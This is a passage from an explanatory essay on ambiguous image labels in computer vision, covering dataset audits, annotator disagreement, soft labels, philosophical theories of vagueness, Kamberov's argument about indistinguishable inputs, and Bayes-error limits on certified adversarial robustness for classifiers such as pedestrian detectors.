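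In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) rechecked the labels of the whole ImageNet validation set. Six models proposed labels, and the researchers kept the original label without human review where all six agreed with it. That left 24,889 images for human raters. For each proposed label, five raters answered "yes" if they were 95% sure that it applied, "no" if they were 95% sure that it did not, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each rater errs and gives more weight to the reliable ones. This works well against slips, but it assumes that every proposed label is either right or wrong, so it treats all disagreement as error, even when the class definition leaves the case open. The researchers discarded the 3,163 images (6.3%) that had no label left. Any images that people could not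 settle are likely to be among those.

Newer audits have changed the figures, but they still disagree, even on how many ImageNet pictures show more than one class. Volkov and colleagues report 33.3% and contrast it with earlier results of 11.0% to 21.6%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16%, based on Beyer and colleagues' labels, and cites another team's 30.0% from a sample of 1,000 images. The audits used the same photographs but differed in their sampling, their instructions and how hard annotators had to look, so any rate of ambiguity should be reported with the procedure that produced it.

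Recent audits have also found labeling errors in images that people had expected to be difficult. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of 10,980 images, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of them carry a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for mistakes in the checking. A team that searches for ambiguous images by collecting its classifier's failures will therefore pick up many annotation errors. Street data contain such errors too. Gala (2026), in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, cites an audit of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, which found that at least 24.6% of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate.

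### Asking the same person twice

Votes from different people cannot show how steady each person is. Two studies asked some of their annotators the same question again.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022) introduces SQUID-E, a dataset meant to contain images that people find uncertain. The images come from videos, because photographers usually publish only their clear pictures. The team collected 100 videos for each of 20 kinds of event and extracted six frames from each video, which gave 12,000 images. For 1,800 of them, annotators moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how sure they were that the frame came from, say, a wedding video. Each of these frames received six ratings.

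The rank correlation between different annotators was 0.673. When five annotators rated 60 of their frames again five months later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.788. So a good part of the difference between two people would also appear between one person's ratings made five months apart. Sanders and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in what people looked at, what they knew and how they turned a feeling of doubt into a percentage. For instance, a frame from the wedding of Princess Ayako of Japan is easier for someone who followed the news.

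Sliders add another difficulty because people are poor at expressing confidence as a number. Gala reports the same from a study of more than 100 people annotating murky underwater images. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numbers and asked for "yes", "no" or "unsure" about each digit. In one of their two schemes, a "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's scores are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 therefore contributes two thirds to 4 and one third to 9. The soft label is the average over all annotators.

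The second study with repeated questions comes from the timber trade. In *O klasifikaciji slik v ne-enolično določljive razrede* (on classifying images into classes that are not uniquely identifiable), Muhovič, Tabernik and Skočaj (2020) had eight lay people and four experts sort 150 pictures of planks into eight quality classes. The classes differ in details such as the shade of the wood and the size and number of knots. The participants did not know that fifty of the pictures were repeats.

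No expert put more than 70% of the repeated planks into the same class both times, and two of the lay people managed only 30% and 40%. The experts matched the reference labels between 44% and 60% of the time, and the best lay person did so 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the researchers accepted any class that at least one of the other experts had chosen, some experts' scores rose above 80%, so most of their "errors" were answers that a colleague had also given. Some of this doubt comes from the images, because the experts normally have more to go on than one picture. But a plank with slightly too many knots for one class and slightly too few for the next would be hard to classify even in person.

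A neural network trained on the reference labels scored higher than everyone, and it always gave the same answer for the same plank. Its score dropped markedly when the researchers used another expert's answers as the reference, because it had learned one standard for grading planks that the other experts did not fully share.

### What a split vote leaves open

Suppose that seven of ten annotators choose "pedestrian" and three do not. They may have been looking at the dark shape, at a construction worker whom the guide does not mention, or at an ordinary pedestrian in a tedious batch at the end of the day. The entropy and the ambiguity score are the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out whether a better view, a clearer rule or a second look brings the annotators into agreement. Kisel and colleagues studied a set of challenging images where a language model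 had contradicted trained annotators, and found that the annotators accepted or added the model's answer in about half of the cases.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 80% of all competent people would say "person" and 20% would say "post". Five annotators drawn at random would all say "person" with probability 0.8⁵, so about 33% of such images would enter the dataset with no sign of doubt. It takes 14 annotators to have a 95% chance of at least one dissent, and 59 if only 5% of people would dissent. Small panels also give rough estimates of the shares. Even with 51 votes, a true share of 80% can easily appear as anything from 69% to 91%, and Sanders and colleagues concede that six ratings are too few to capture the distribution for an image.

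More annotators do not help if they all have the same reason to give an arbitrary answer. If a hundred people apply the foot rule to the letter, they will all label a wheelchair user "rider", and every agreement statistic will be perfect. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own work. Their annotators used one table of class definitions, so a wrong definition affects every image of that class. The annotators also shared a European background, which may have influenced how they labelled classes such as "abaya". The plank study measured the effect of a shared background. Answers were similar among lay people and similar among experts, but differed between the two groups, so a panel drawn from only one group would have overstated how much people agree. Gala quotes an older argument that very detailed guidelines only make agreement scores look better, because they force people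 into choices they may not believe in.

### Are vote shares probabilities?

Peterson and colleagues suggest using the share of annotators who choose each label as an estimate of p(y|x), the probability that an image x belongs to class y. If 70% of people see a cat in an image, the probability that it shows a cat would be about 0.7. This matters for safety because these probabilities determine the lowest error rate any classifier can reach.

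When the ambiguity comes from the image, it makes sense to read the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that it is correct, because the dark shape is either a person or a post. But the two numbers can differ. Suppose 70 of every hundred such shapes are people, and all annotators know it. Annotators who must pick one label and want to be right as often as possible will all pick "person", so the vote share is 100% although the probability is 70%. The two match only if annotators choose each label about as often as it is correct.

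The probability that an ambiguous image shows a particular class also depends on where the image comes from. Each participant in CIFAR-10H saw 20 pictures of every class. If a blurred crop fits a person and a post equally well, it shows a person half the time in a collection with as many people as posts. On a road with nine posts for every pedestrian, it shows a person one time in ten. Votes from the balanced collection would mislead a developer working on that road. To check whether vote shares match probabilities in street scenes, someone would have to take shapes that later frames identify and see whether those with 70% of votes for "person" are people 70% of the time.

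Peterson and colleagues showed that soft labels help in training. Networks trained on them classified 84.5% of other CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 83.5% for networks trained on single labels, and the gain was 2 points on the images least similar to the training set. This suggests that the vote shares are closer to the truth than a flat 1 and 0, but it doesn't show that they are correct probabilities. Part of such a gain could also come from the extra votes correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits that their annotators disagreed about. One small network scored 72.5% when trained on the original labels, 69.8% on the majority of the new votes, and 73.7% on soft labels from the same votes, so the soft labels did contribute something.

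Somebody wrote each MNIST digit and meant a particular number, so "a 70% chance that this is a 4" is a claim about what the writer meant. That reading doesn't work for the blended digits in Ambiguous-MNIST. Nobody wrote them, so no intended number can settle which label is right. Their labels come from another model's probabilities, and the new annotators' majority differed from those labels for about 33% of the images, compared with 3% for MNIST.

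The same is true of definition-based ambiguity. If six of ten annotators label the construction worker "pedestrian", 0.6 is a fair estimate of the probability that the next annotator from that group, using that labeling guide, will choose the same label. Adding a sentence about construction workers to the guide could raise that probability to 1.

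## Classes without a sharp boundary

One extra sentence in the labelling guide can settle the construction worker's label, because construction workers are easy to tell from other people. Vans and trucks are harder, because vehicles come in every size in between. A series of 1,000 sharp computer-drawn pictures could show a small delivery van gradually turning into a heavy truck, with each vehicle bigger than the one before by too little for anyone to tell neighbouring pictures apart. Everyone would label the first picture "van" and the last one "truck". But it seems absurd that a change nobody can see could turn a van into a truck, and if no step does, the last picture must show a van too.

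This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) starts with a heap of a million grains of sand. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never stops it being a heap, so a single grain is also a heap. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) uses the number of hairs on a man's head, an example philosophers credit to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the argument requires a finite series of values along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, such as the number of grains or the size of the vehicle. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, like the pictures in the middle of the van series.

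### What is the correct label in a borderline case?

Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that a statement about a borderline case is either true or false, and that we cannot know which. On this epistemic view, one picture in the series is the last van and the next is a truck. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, calls the view "bizarre-seeming", though he grants that it has a clear attraction. It keeps ordinary logic intact and explains our ignorance. On this view, you can know that a picture shows a van only if very similar pictures also show vans, a requirement called a margin for error. Near the boundary, some of those pictures show trucks, so even a correct answer is a lucky guess.

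If Williamson is right, every picture has exactly one correct label, and a classifier's accuracy on the series is a definite number that nobody can find out. No measurement of the vehicles would reveal where the class "van" ends, whereas a closer look could settle what the dark shape at dusk is.

Fine's 1975 paper is the classic case for supervaluationism, which treats vagueness as a lack of meaning, not of knowledge. He defines a number as "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. This definition doesn't cover 14, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false until someone extends the definition. On this view, a vague sentence is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words fully precise.

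For a picture in the middle of the series, neither "van" nor "truck" is then correct by itself, but "van or truck" is, because the vehicle is one or the other wherever you draw the line. This also resolves the paradox, which depends on the premise that no single step turns a van into a truck. That premise is false because every acceptable line has a last van, although no particular step marks the change on all of those lines.

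Supervaluationism suits labelling guides well because a new rule is a decision about language, and such a decision can close the gap. In the earlier example with 30 undecided labels, the measured accuracy could be anything from 92% to 95%. Under supervaluationism, if the guide leaves all 30 cases open, it is true that the accuracy is at least 92%, but neither true nor false that it is at least 93%.

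A third view is that truth comes in degrees. According to *primer on vagueness*, if Harry is borderline bald, "Harry is bald" is neither fully true nor fully false. Similarly, the 500th picture might show a van to degree 0.5, and its correct label would be a soft label split equally between the two classes. Each step along the series makes "this is a van" slightly less true, and over 999 steps these small losses add up to a large one. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, favours this approach because he thinks the other two rely on borders that nobody can defend.

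Fine had already objected to degrees of truth with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red that is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and small" is not false. If "pink", "red" and "small" are each true of the blob to degree 0.5, any rule that uses only those degrees must give both sentences the same value. A classifier's softmax step avoids this problem by making the class scores add up to 1, so a higher score for "van" leaves less for "truck" and any other classes. But someone still has to explain why the correct score for a picture is 0.62 rather than 0.61.

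Philosophers have not settled on any of these views, and Fine himself became dissatisfied with supervaluationism. Williamson's review of Fine's 2020 book on vagueness describes a theorem that explains part of the difficulty. Fine wanted to describe a sorites series in a way that agrees with the clear cases at both ends and rules out every sharp division in between. He proved that, under very general conditions, this cannot be done in standard logic with a word for "definitely" added. Williamson thinks it a safe bet that "there is no pain-free thorough understanding of the phenomena," and he doubts Fine's own solution, which gives up standard logic.

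### Why some look-alikes must get different labels

Developers can see how vagueness affects a classifier without choosing between these views. Kamberov's argument in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) depends only on which inputs people can tell apart. He calls two different inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart at the time. One example is a pair of cat pictures that look the same to most people, but the image classifier MobileNetV2 labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian".

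The argument has three premises:

1. The classifier gives every input exactly one label.
2. It uses at least two different labels.
3. A chain of Doppelgängers links any two inputs, so that you can get from one to the other in steps that nobody can see.

The classifier must therefore give different labels to some pair of Doppelgängers. The chain between any two inputs with different labels contains such a pair. The last input in the chain with the starting label is followed by an input with a different label, and nobody can tell the two apart.

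Kamberov's own example uses Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed percentage of the value. Suppose people judge the brightness of a lamp on a scale from 1 to 2 and notice only differences of 10% or more. Steps of 9% are then invisible, and nine steps are enough to get from one end to the other:

1 → 1.09 → 1.188 → 1.295 → 1.412 → 1.539 → 1.677 → 1.828 → 1.993 → 2

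The last step is under 0.4%. Anyone can tell 1 from 2, but nobody can tell neighbouring values in the chain apart. If a classifier labels everything below 1.5 "dim" and everything else "bright", it separates 1.412 from 1.539. Moving the threshold only changes which pair it separates, and a rule with several dim and bright bands separates more pairs. More training cannot help, because the argument does not depend on how developers built the classifier.

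The 10% figure is invented, but psychologists have measured limits of this kind since the nineteenth century. Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's Torment*, cites William Preyer's 1875 experiments on musical pitch. People could not tell a given tone from any other within a certain interval, whose width depended on the tone.

### Kamberov's test for a well-defined problem

Kamberov calls a classification problem with a given number of labels well defined if some classifier can use every label without separating any pair of Doppelgängers. Two inputs belong to the same group if a chain of Doppelgängers links them. A classifier that never separates Doppelgängers must give every input in a group the same label, so the problem is well defined exactly when there are at least as many groups as labels. The lamp's inputs form a single group, so even a problem with two labels is not well defined.

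He also shows how a small change can make the problem well defined. Suppose the lamp clicks whenever its brightness passes 1.5, so people can always tell values on one side from values on the other, however close they are. No chain crosses 1.5 any more, so splitting the scale there is the only way to divide it into two classes without separating Doppelgängers. Dividing it into three classes is still impossible.

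This test uses the number of labels but not their meanings. If the images in a project formed three groups, all three ways of dividing them into two classes would pass, even one that put vans and pedestrians together. A problem can also pass when the definition of a class is ambiguous. For example, a photograph of a construction worker in plain view might have no chain to any image of a non-pedestrian, but annotators still would not know whether the guide counts the worker as a pedestrian. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that every label can be decided, although failing it does show that the problem has no boundary people can see.

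### A similar argument from topology

Turnbull and Čevora (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, without using any facts about human perception. They call a classifier stable if every input has some region around it, however small, in which the label stays the same. On the scale from 1 to 2, no classifier with two labels is stable. With a threshold at 1.5, for example, every region around 1.5 contains both dim and bright values. The same holds for any connected space, meaning one that is not made up of separate pieces.

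Turnbull and Čevora's argument requires a continuous space, in which changes can be as small as you like. Digital images do not form such a space, because each pixel has a limited number of levels. Every image is therefore a separate point, and any classifier is stable in the formal sense. For this reason, Turnbull and Čevora also discuss instability under changes above some minimum size. Kamberov's argument, by contrast, works for a finite set of images, provided that the steps between them are too small for people to see.

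Turnbull and Čevora also argue that the problem fades as resolution rises, because unstable points take up a shrinking share of the space. Their calculation covers shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of an image near the boundary, and it does not apply to every boundary. For example, a classifier might label an image "bright" if its average pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above one half. If the pixel values are random, about 27% of images lie within a distance of 0.1 of the boundary (measured as the square root of the summed squared changes), whether they have a thousand pixels or a million. Spread evenly over a million pixels, a change of that size is 0.0001 per pixel, which nobody could see. This shows that higher resolution alone does not solve the problem, though it does not show that street images have the same problem, because random pixels look like static.

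### Do real images form a chain?

Kamberov's conclusion applies to street images only if chains of Doppelgängers link them. Such chains exist if any grid of pixels counts as an image. A colour image of the size used in the first section has 1,082,880 values with 256 levels each. You can turn any such image into any other by changing one value by one level at a time, in at most 276,134,400 steps, each too small to see. But many of the images along the way would look like double exposures, which a car's camera would rarely record.

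Fog gives a more realistic chain. As fog thickens in steps too small to see, a clear view of a pedestrian can turn into a completely grey frame. The same road without the pedestrian can end in the same grey frame. Joining the two series at that frame gives a chain from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" made up of images that a camera could record. A project could rule out dense fog by restricting where and when the car drives, but darkness and distance can hide a pedestrian just as gradually.

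But a test set usually contains no chains. People can tell almost any two of its photographs apart, so nearly every photograph forms its own group, and the problem passes Kamberov's test however the photographs are labelled. The images that would link these photographs appear only once the car is on the road.

People may be able to tell neighbours in a chain apart if they have a third item to compare them with. Someone who sees only the lamps at 1.09 and 1.188 cannot tell them apart. If the person also sees a lamp at 1, they can see that it differs from the lamp at 1.188 but not from the one at 1.09, and can work out that those two differ. Kamberov allows for this by defining Doppelgängers relative to a person, a time and a context. He also points out that two images that each look the same as a third often look different from each other, as the lamps at 1 and 1.188 do. He notes that research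 on visual metamers (physically different images that look the same) assumes that two such images always look the same as each other. Under that assumption, no chain could link images that look different.

### Would an "unsure" label or a score help?

Suppose the classifier can also output "unsure" and does so for lamps from 1.4 to 1.6. It now has two boundaries instead of one. It labels a lamp at 1.39 "dim" and one at 1.41 "unsure", although nobody can tell the two lamps apart, and the same happens around 1.6. The problem is now harder by Kamberov's test, since three labels need three groups. Fine noticed the same pattern in language. If Herbert is borderline bald and James has slightly less hair, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

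Kamberov gives a related warning about using a label such as "NA" for inputs unlike the training data. If the training data cover only part of a group, some inputs labeled "NA" will look exactly like training images.

The extra label is still useful because it can prevent one Doppelgänger from being labelled "dim" and the other "bright". If "unsure" covers 1.4 to 1.6, every dim lamp differs from every bright one by more than 14%, so people can always tell them apart. A band from 1.45 to 1.55 would be too narrow, since 1.44 and 1.56 differ by only about 8%. With a wide enough band, if two Doppelgängers get different labels, one of those labels is "unsure". How bad that is depends on what the car does when its classifier outputs "unsure".

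Scores avoid the jump if Doppelgängers can have slightly different scores. Kamberov calls a score perceptually regular if it is constant within each group, but on the lamp scale every lamp would then need the same score, making the score useless. The base-2 logarithm of the brightness, by contrast, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along the scale and differs by at most 0.14 between lamps that people cannot tell apart. Turnbull and Čevora's result also does not apply to classifiers that output probabilities. But the jump returns when software turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake. Software could instead brake harder as the score rises, but then it might brake too gently for a real pedestrian with a middling score.

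### How common and how dangerous are such pairs?

Kamberov's argument proves that at least one such pair exists, but not that there are many. With a threshold at 1.5, every lamp between about 1.364 and 1.65 has a Doppelgänger with the other label. If brightness is spread evenly over the scale, 29% of lamps fall in this range. If 99% of lamps are below 1.3 or above 1.7, at most 1% do.

In another of Kamberov's examples, the inputs are positive numbers that become rarer as they get larger, following half of a bell curve. If the classifier's boundary is at ε and people notice differences of a factor w or more, the share of inputs with a differently labelled Doppelgänger is

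erf(wε) − erf(ε/w)

where erf, the error function, gives areas under the curve. With w = 1.1, the share is 9.0% for a boundary at 0.8, 3.4% at 1.5 and about 0.01% at 3. A boundary in a region with few inputs therefore causes few such pairs. Kamberov does not estimate the share for street images, which would require knowing how often a car encounters images near the boundary.

He also proves that, if a problem is well defined and the classifier is accurate enough, every input it gets wrong has a Doppelgänger that it labels differently. If each input's Doppelgängers make up at least 1% of its class, the classifier is accurate enough once it recognises more than 99% of every class. Any one photograph's Doppelgängers are probably a far smaller share of its class, so the required accuracy would be much closer to 100%.

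Whether a pair is dangerous depends on where the classifier changes its answer. If it switches from "van" to "truck" in the middle of the series, both labels are defensible, and the switch does harm only if the car treats the two classes very differently. Turnbull and Čevora show a more worrying case, a picture of a pig that a vision system labels "airliner" after someone adds a faint, carefully designed pattern. The picture clearly shows a pig, and Kamberov's argument does not imply that a classifier must change its answer there. With a threshold at 1.5, for example, the label does not change among clearly dim lamps or among clearly bright ones.

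Developers can therefore require two images that look alike to get the same label only if one of them is a clear case. Proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to an image make most sense for clear cases. "Clear case" is itself vague, but a project can leave a margin by counting only images that are far from doubtful.

### Where people and classifiers switch from duck to rabbit

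To test whether classifiers change their answers at the same point as people, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, created pictures of animals between a duck and a rabbit. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns a text prompt into a list of numbers that guides the picture. The researchers mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. They also used six guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and made ten images for each combination, 300 in all.

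Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight classifiers trained on ImageNet classified the same images. Since ImageNet has no single class for either animal, the researchers averaged each classifier's probabilities over two duck classes and three rabbit classes, then rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. They fitted S-shaped curves to the results for both people and classifiers to find the proportion of rabbit at which the two answers were equally likely.

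| Test | People | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Duck to rabbit: proportion of rabbit at the switch | 46.9% to 49.4% | 36.2% to 46.4% |
| Elephant to rabbit: proportion of rabbit at the switch | 48.1% to 52.6% | 43.9% to 53.1% |

The ranges cover the averages at all six guidance scales. Classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, so there were mixtures that most people would call a duck but a classifier would more often call a rabbit. Failure to recognise the animals does not explain this difference, since seven of the eight classifiers correctly labelled all 120 images made from the pure prompts and the eighth made one mistake.

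The difference was smaller for elephants and rabbits, which Hu and colleagues tested with 20 other people. They conclude that people were again less biased than classifiers, but at the lowest guidance scale, seven of the eight classifiers switched closer to the 50% mark than people did. That mark is only the midpoint between two lists of numbers, so being closer to it does not make an answer more correct, and comparing people with classifiers is more informative than comparing either with the mark.

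The researchers also report that most classifiers switched more abruptly than people. At the highest guidance scale for ducks and rabbits, the slope of the curve was 6.79 for people and between 8.52 and 9.03 for seven classifiers. The eighth, AlexNet from 2012, had a slope of 3.92. These figures may be unreliable, because many of the slopes lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals. For example, the interval for people's slope of 6.79 is 4.70 to 6.27.

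The choice of classes may explain part of the early switch to "rabbit". The two duck classes are "drake", a male duck, and "red-breasted merganser", one species of duck, so a mixed animal may fit them less well than it fits "hare". The classifiers could still recognise every pure duck, because the rabbit classes fit a pure duck much worse. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated images.

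The experiment does not test Kamberov's chain, because the proportions were ten percentage points apart and the ten images at each setting differed from one another. Participants also had no "unsure" option, so anyone who saw a mixture of both animals had to pick one. For a pedestrian detector, a comparable experiment would use borderline cases that cars encounter, such as people disappearing into fog or riders slowing to a stop, and would let participants say they cannot tell.

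## How ambiguity limits accuracy and robustness

Suppose a car's camera records many dark shapes at dusk that can't be told apart by their pixels, and later frames show that 60% were posts and 40% were people. A classifier that sees only the early frames has to give all of these shapes the same label, so it gets at least 40% of them wrong, however much it is trained. The average of this unavoidable error over all images is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution of images and labels.

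### The error no classifier can avoid

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the standard formula:

Bayes error = E[1 − maxₖ p(y = k | x)]

Here p(y = k | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k, and E is the average over all images, weighted by how often each occurs. The best possible classifier picks the most probable class for every image and is wrong whenever another class is correct.

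If 95% of images are clear and the other 5% show dark shapes that each have a 60% chance of being a post and a 40% chance of being a person, the best guess for a dark shape is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so no classifier can score above 98%. To reach 98%, a classifier must label every dark shape "post" and so miss every person among them. A classifier that labels them all "person" scores 97% but misses nobody. Later frames would lower the Bayes error by making most of the shapes clear.

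The 98% limit has a different meaning when the probabilities are annotators' votes. If 60% of annotators choose "post" and 40% choose "person" for each ambiguous image, 98% is the highest expected agreement between a classifier and one annotator picked at random per image. But many test sets store a majority vote. With a very large panel, the majority for each of these images is "post", and a classifier can match all the labels. With five annotators per image, the majority is "post" about 68% of the time, which puts the limit at 98.4%. The top score on the same images is therefore 98%, 98.4% or 100%, depending on how the team turned votes into labels, and none of these numbers measures how many of the shapes were people.

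This calculation also counts annotators' slips as ambiguity. If each annotator clicks the wrong name on 2% of the clear images, the formula gives a Bayes error of nearly 4% instead of 2%. Disagreements that a clearer labelling guide would settle also raise the estimate.

Classifiers can exceed such estimated limits on accuracy, as they do on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures at 3.1% to 5.2%, which would limit accuracy to about 97% at most. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best classifiers score about 100% on CIFAR-10. This can happen if the official labels are more predictable than the estimate assumes.

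### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, although the classifier labelled the original correctly. The picture of a pig that a vision system labelled "airliner" is one. Researchers usually measure the alteration by its ℓ∞ size, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or its ℓ2 size, which is the square root of the summed squared changes.

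Everyone can see that the altered picture shows a pig, so a classifier that labels it as anything else is wrong, and another classifier may get it right. The image of the dark shape is unaltered but ambiguous, so even a better classifier can only guess from the same frame.

A robustness test can count a switch to the correct label as a failure. If an annotator guessed "person" for a dark shape in an image and the classifier switches from "person" to "post" after a tiny change to the image, the test records a successful attack, although "post" may be the right answer.

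Developers defend against adversarial examples mainly by training on them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the resulting networks withstand the kinds of attack used in training, but that verification software cannot prove them robust in a reasonable time. Certified training produces networks that are easier to prove robust but usually less accurate on unaltered images.

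The simplest kind of proof, described in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), uses intervals. Each pixel value may lie anywhere in a small range around its original value. The software calculates the resulting range for every output of the network's first layer, then for the next layer, and so on to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges grow wider than necessary at each layer, so the method can fail to prove a network robust even when it is.

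Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a classifier gives the expected label and provably keeps it under every perturbation up to a set size. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The test labels are the measure's only standard of correctness, so every guess among them carries over into the score.

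### How a robustness requirement blends the classes

Kamberov proved that when chains of look-alikes connect the classes, some look-alikes must get different labels. Zhang and Sun set out to calculate how much accuracy a classifier loses when it must also keep its label constant around each image.

Robustness requires all images within a set distance of a labelled example to share its label, so each example in effect passes its label to its neighbours. An image near the border between two classes then receives labels from both. Across all examples, this averages each class's distribution of images over the neighbourhood, an operation called convolution, and makes the classes overlap.

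Blending can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. If one image is certainly a van and its neighbour is certainly a truck, a classifier can get both right before blending. Afterwards, each image is equally likely to be a van or a truck, so any answer is wrong half the time. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, blending raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On another artificial dataset, with sharper changes in density, it raised the error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

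Zhang and Sun use the blended distribution to calculate a ceiling on certified robust accuracy. They also count every point in a strip along the border between classes as a failure, because the point's neighbourhood reaches into the other class. For Moons, the ceiling is 85.72%, and a network they trained reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10, the calculation gives a ceiling of 67.49% when no pixel value may change by more than 2/255 of its full range. Zhang and Sun report that the best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave less than five percentage points to gain.

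This ceiling depends on much stronger assumptions than the one for Moons, where a formula gives the exact distribution. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a few thousand images per class lie far apart, and the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

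Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that classes in real datasets may be well separated. They reply that some Bayes error is inevitable because photography and compression lose information, and that in CIFAR-10H people disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This supports some overlap between classes, although stray clicks account for part of the disagreement. But the overlap doesn't explain the size of the gap. The ceiling is 32.5 points below 100%, while the Bayes error before blending is at most 5.2%. Most of the predicted loss therefore comes from the requirement for constant neighbourhoods rather than from images people find ambiguous.

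Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which a classifier is robust at an image only if it agrees with every label that the image and its neighbours can have. No classifier can agree with both "post" and "person" for the same dark shape, so every such shape counts as a failure and the limit in the dusk example falls from 98% to 95%. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 60.12% by the usual measure and 54.26% by this one.

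### Has anyone passed the ceiling?

No network with a deterministic proof appears to have exceeded 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues compared the leading certified training methods in 2026, and their own method did best in this setting, at 65.08%. That is above the 2023 record but still more than two points below 67.49%.

Another kind of certificate gives a different answer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with p_B, the label cannot change under any perturbation of ℓ2 size below

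R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The software estimates the two probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

These results measure perturbations by ℓ2 size, but they can still be compared with the ceiling. If each of 3,072 values changes by at most 2/255, the ℓ2 size is at most √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435. A certificate for ℓ2 size 0.5 therefore covers every perturbation that Zhang and Sun allow. Salman and colleagues had already certified 63% of CIFAR-10 images at 0.5 in 2019, about the same as the 62.84% that Zhang and Sun give as the best result of 2023. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, reached 70.7%. Their classifier uses an image generator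 to estimate how well each class fits a noisy picture, and picks the best fit.

So a certified result has exceeded the ceiling by at least three points, if one accepts certificates that hold with high probability. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because smoothing takes many runs per image, and researchers often certify only a sample of the test set. On a sample of 500 images, a result near 70% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

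There is also reason to expect the ceiling to be too low, because Zhang and Sun's formula counts perturbations twice. It averages over the blended distribution, whose images have already been perturbed, and then perturbs them again. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 4, class B spread evenly from 6.2 to 10.2, and perturbations of up to 1. A boundary at 5.1 is at least 1.1 away from every input, so a classifier can be correct and robust on all of them. But blending extends A up to 5 and B down to 5.2, and the second perturbation extends them to 6 and 4.2. The formula counts everything in the overlap, from 4.2 to 6, as a failure, so it gives a ceiling of 96% even though 100% is possible.

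The blending argument is still right that robustness and accuracy conflict where classes lie close together. But 67.49% is an estimate for one dataset, and a developer can't use it to determine how robust a classifier can be. A safer limit follows from the definition of certified robust accuracy. A certified answer counts only if it is also correct, so this accuracy can never exceed 100% minus the Bayes error for the same images and labels.

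A more lenient robustness requirement reduces accuracy less. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) lets a classifier pass at an image if no more than a small share κ of the neighbouring images get a different label. The upper limit on accuracy rises as κ grows, and the best rule is to give each image the most common label in its neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun cite earlier work in which accuracy fell by only about 5% with κ at 0.1. For a car, whether this leniency is acceptable depends on how likely a camera is to record the neighbours that get a different label.

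### When a small change alters the right answer

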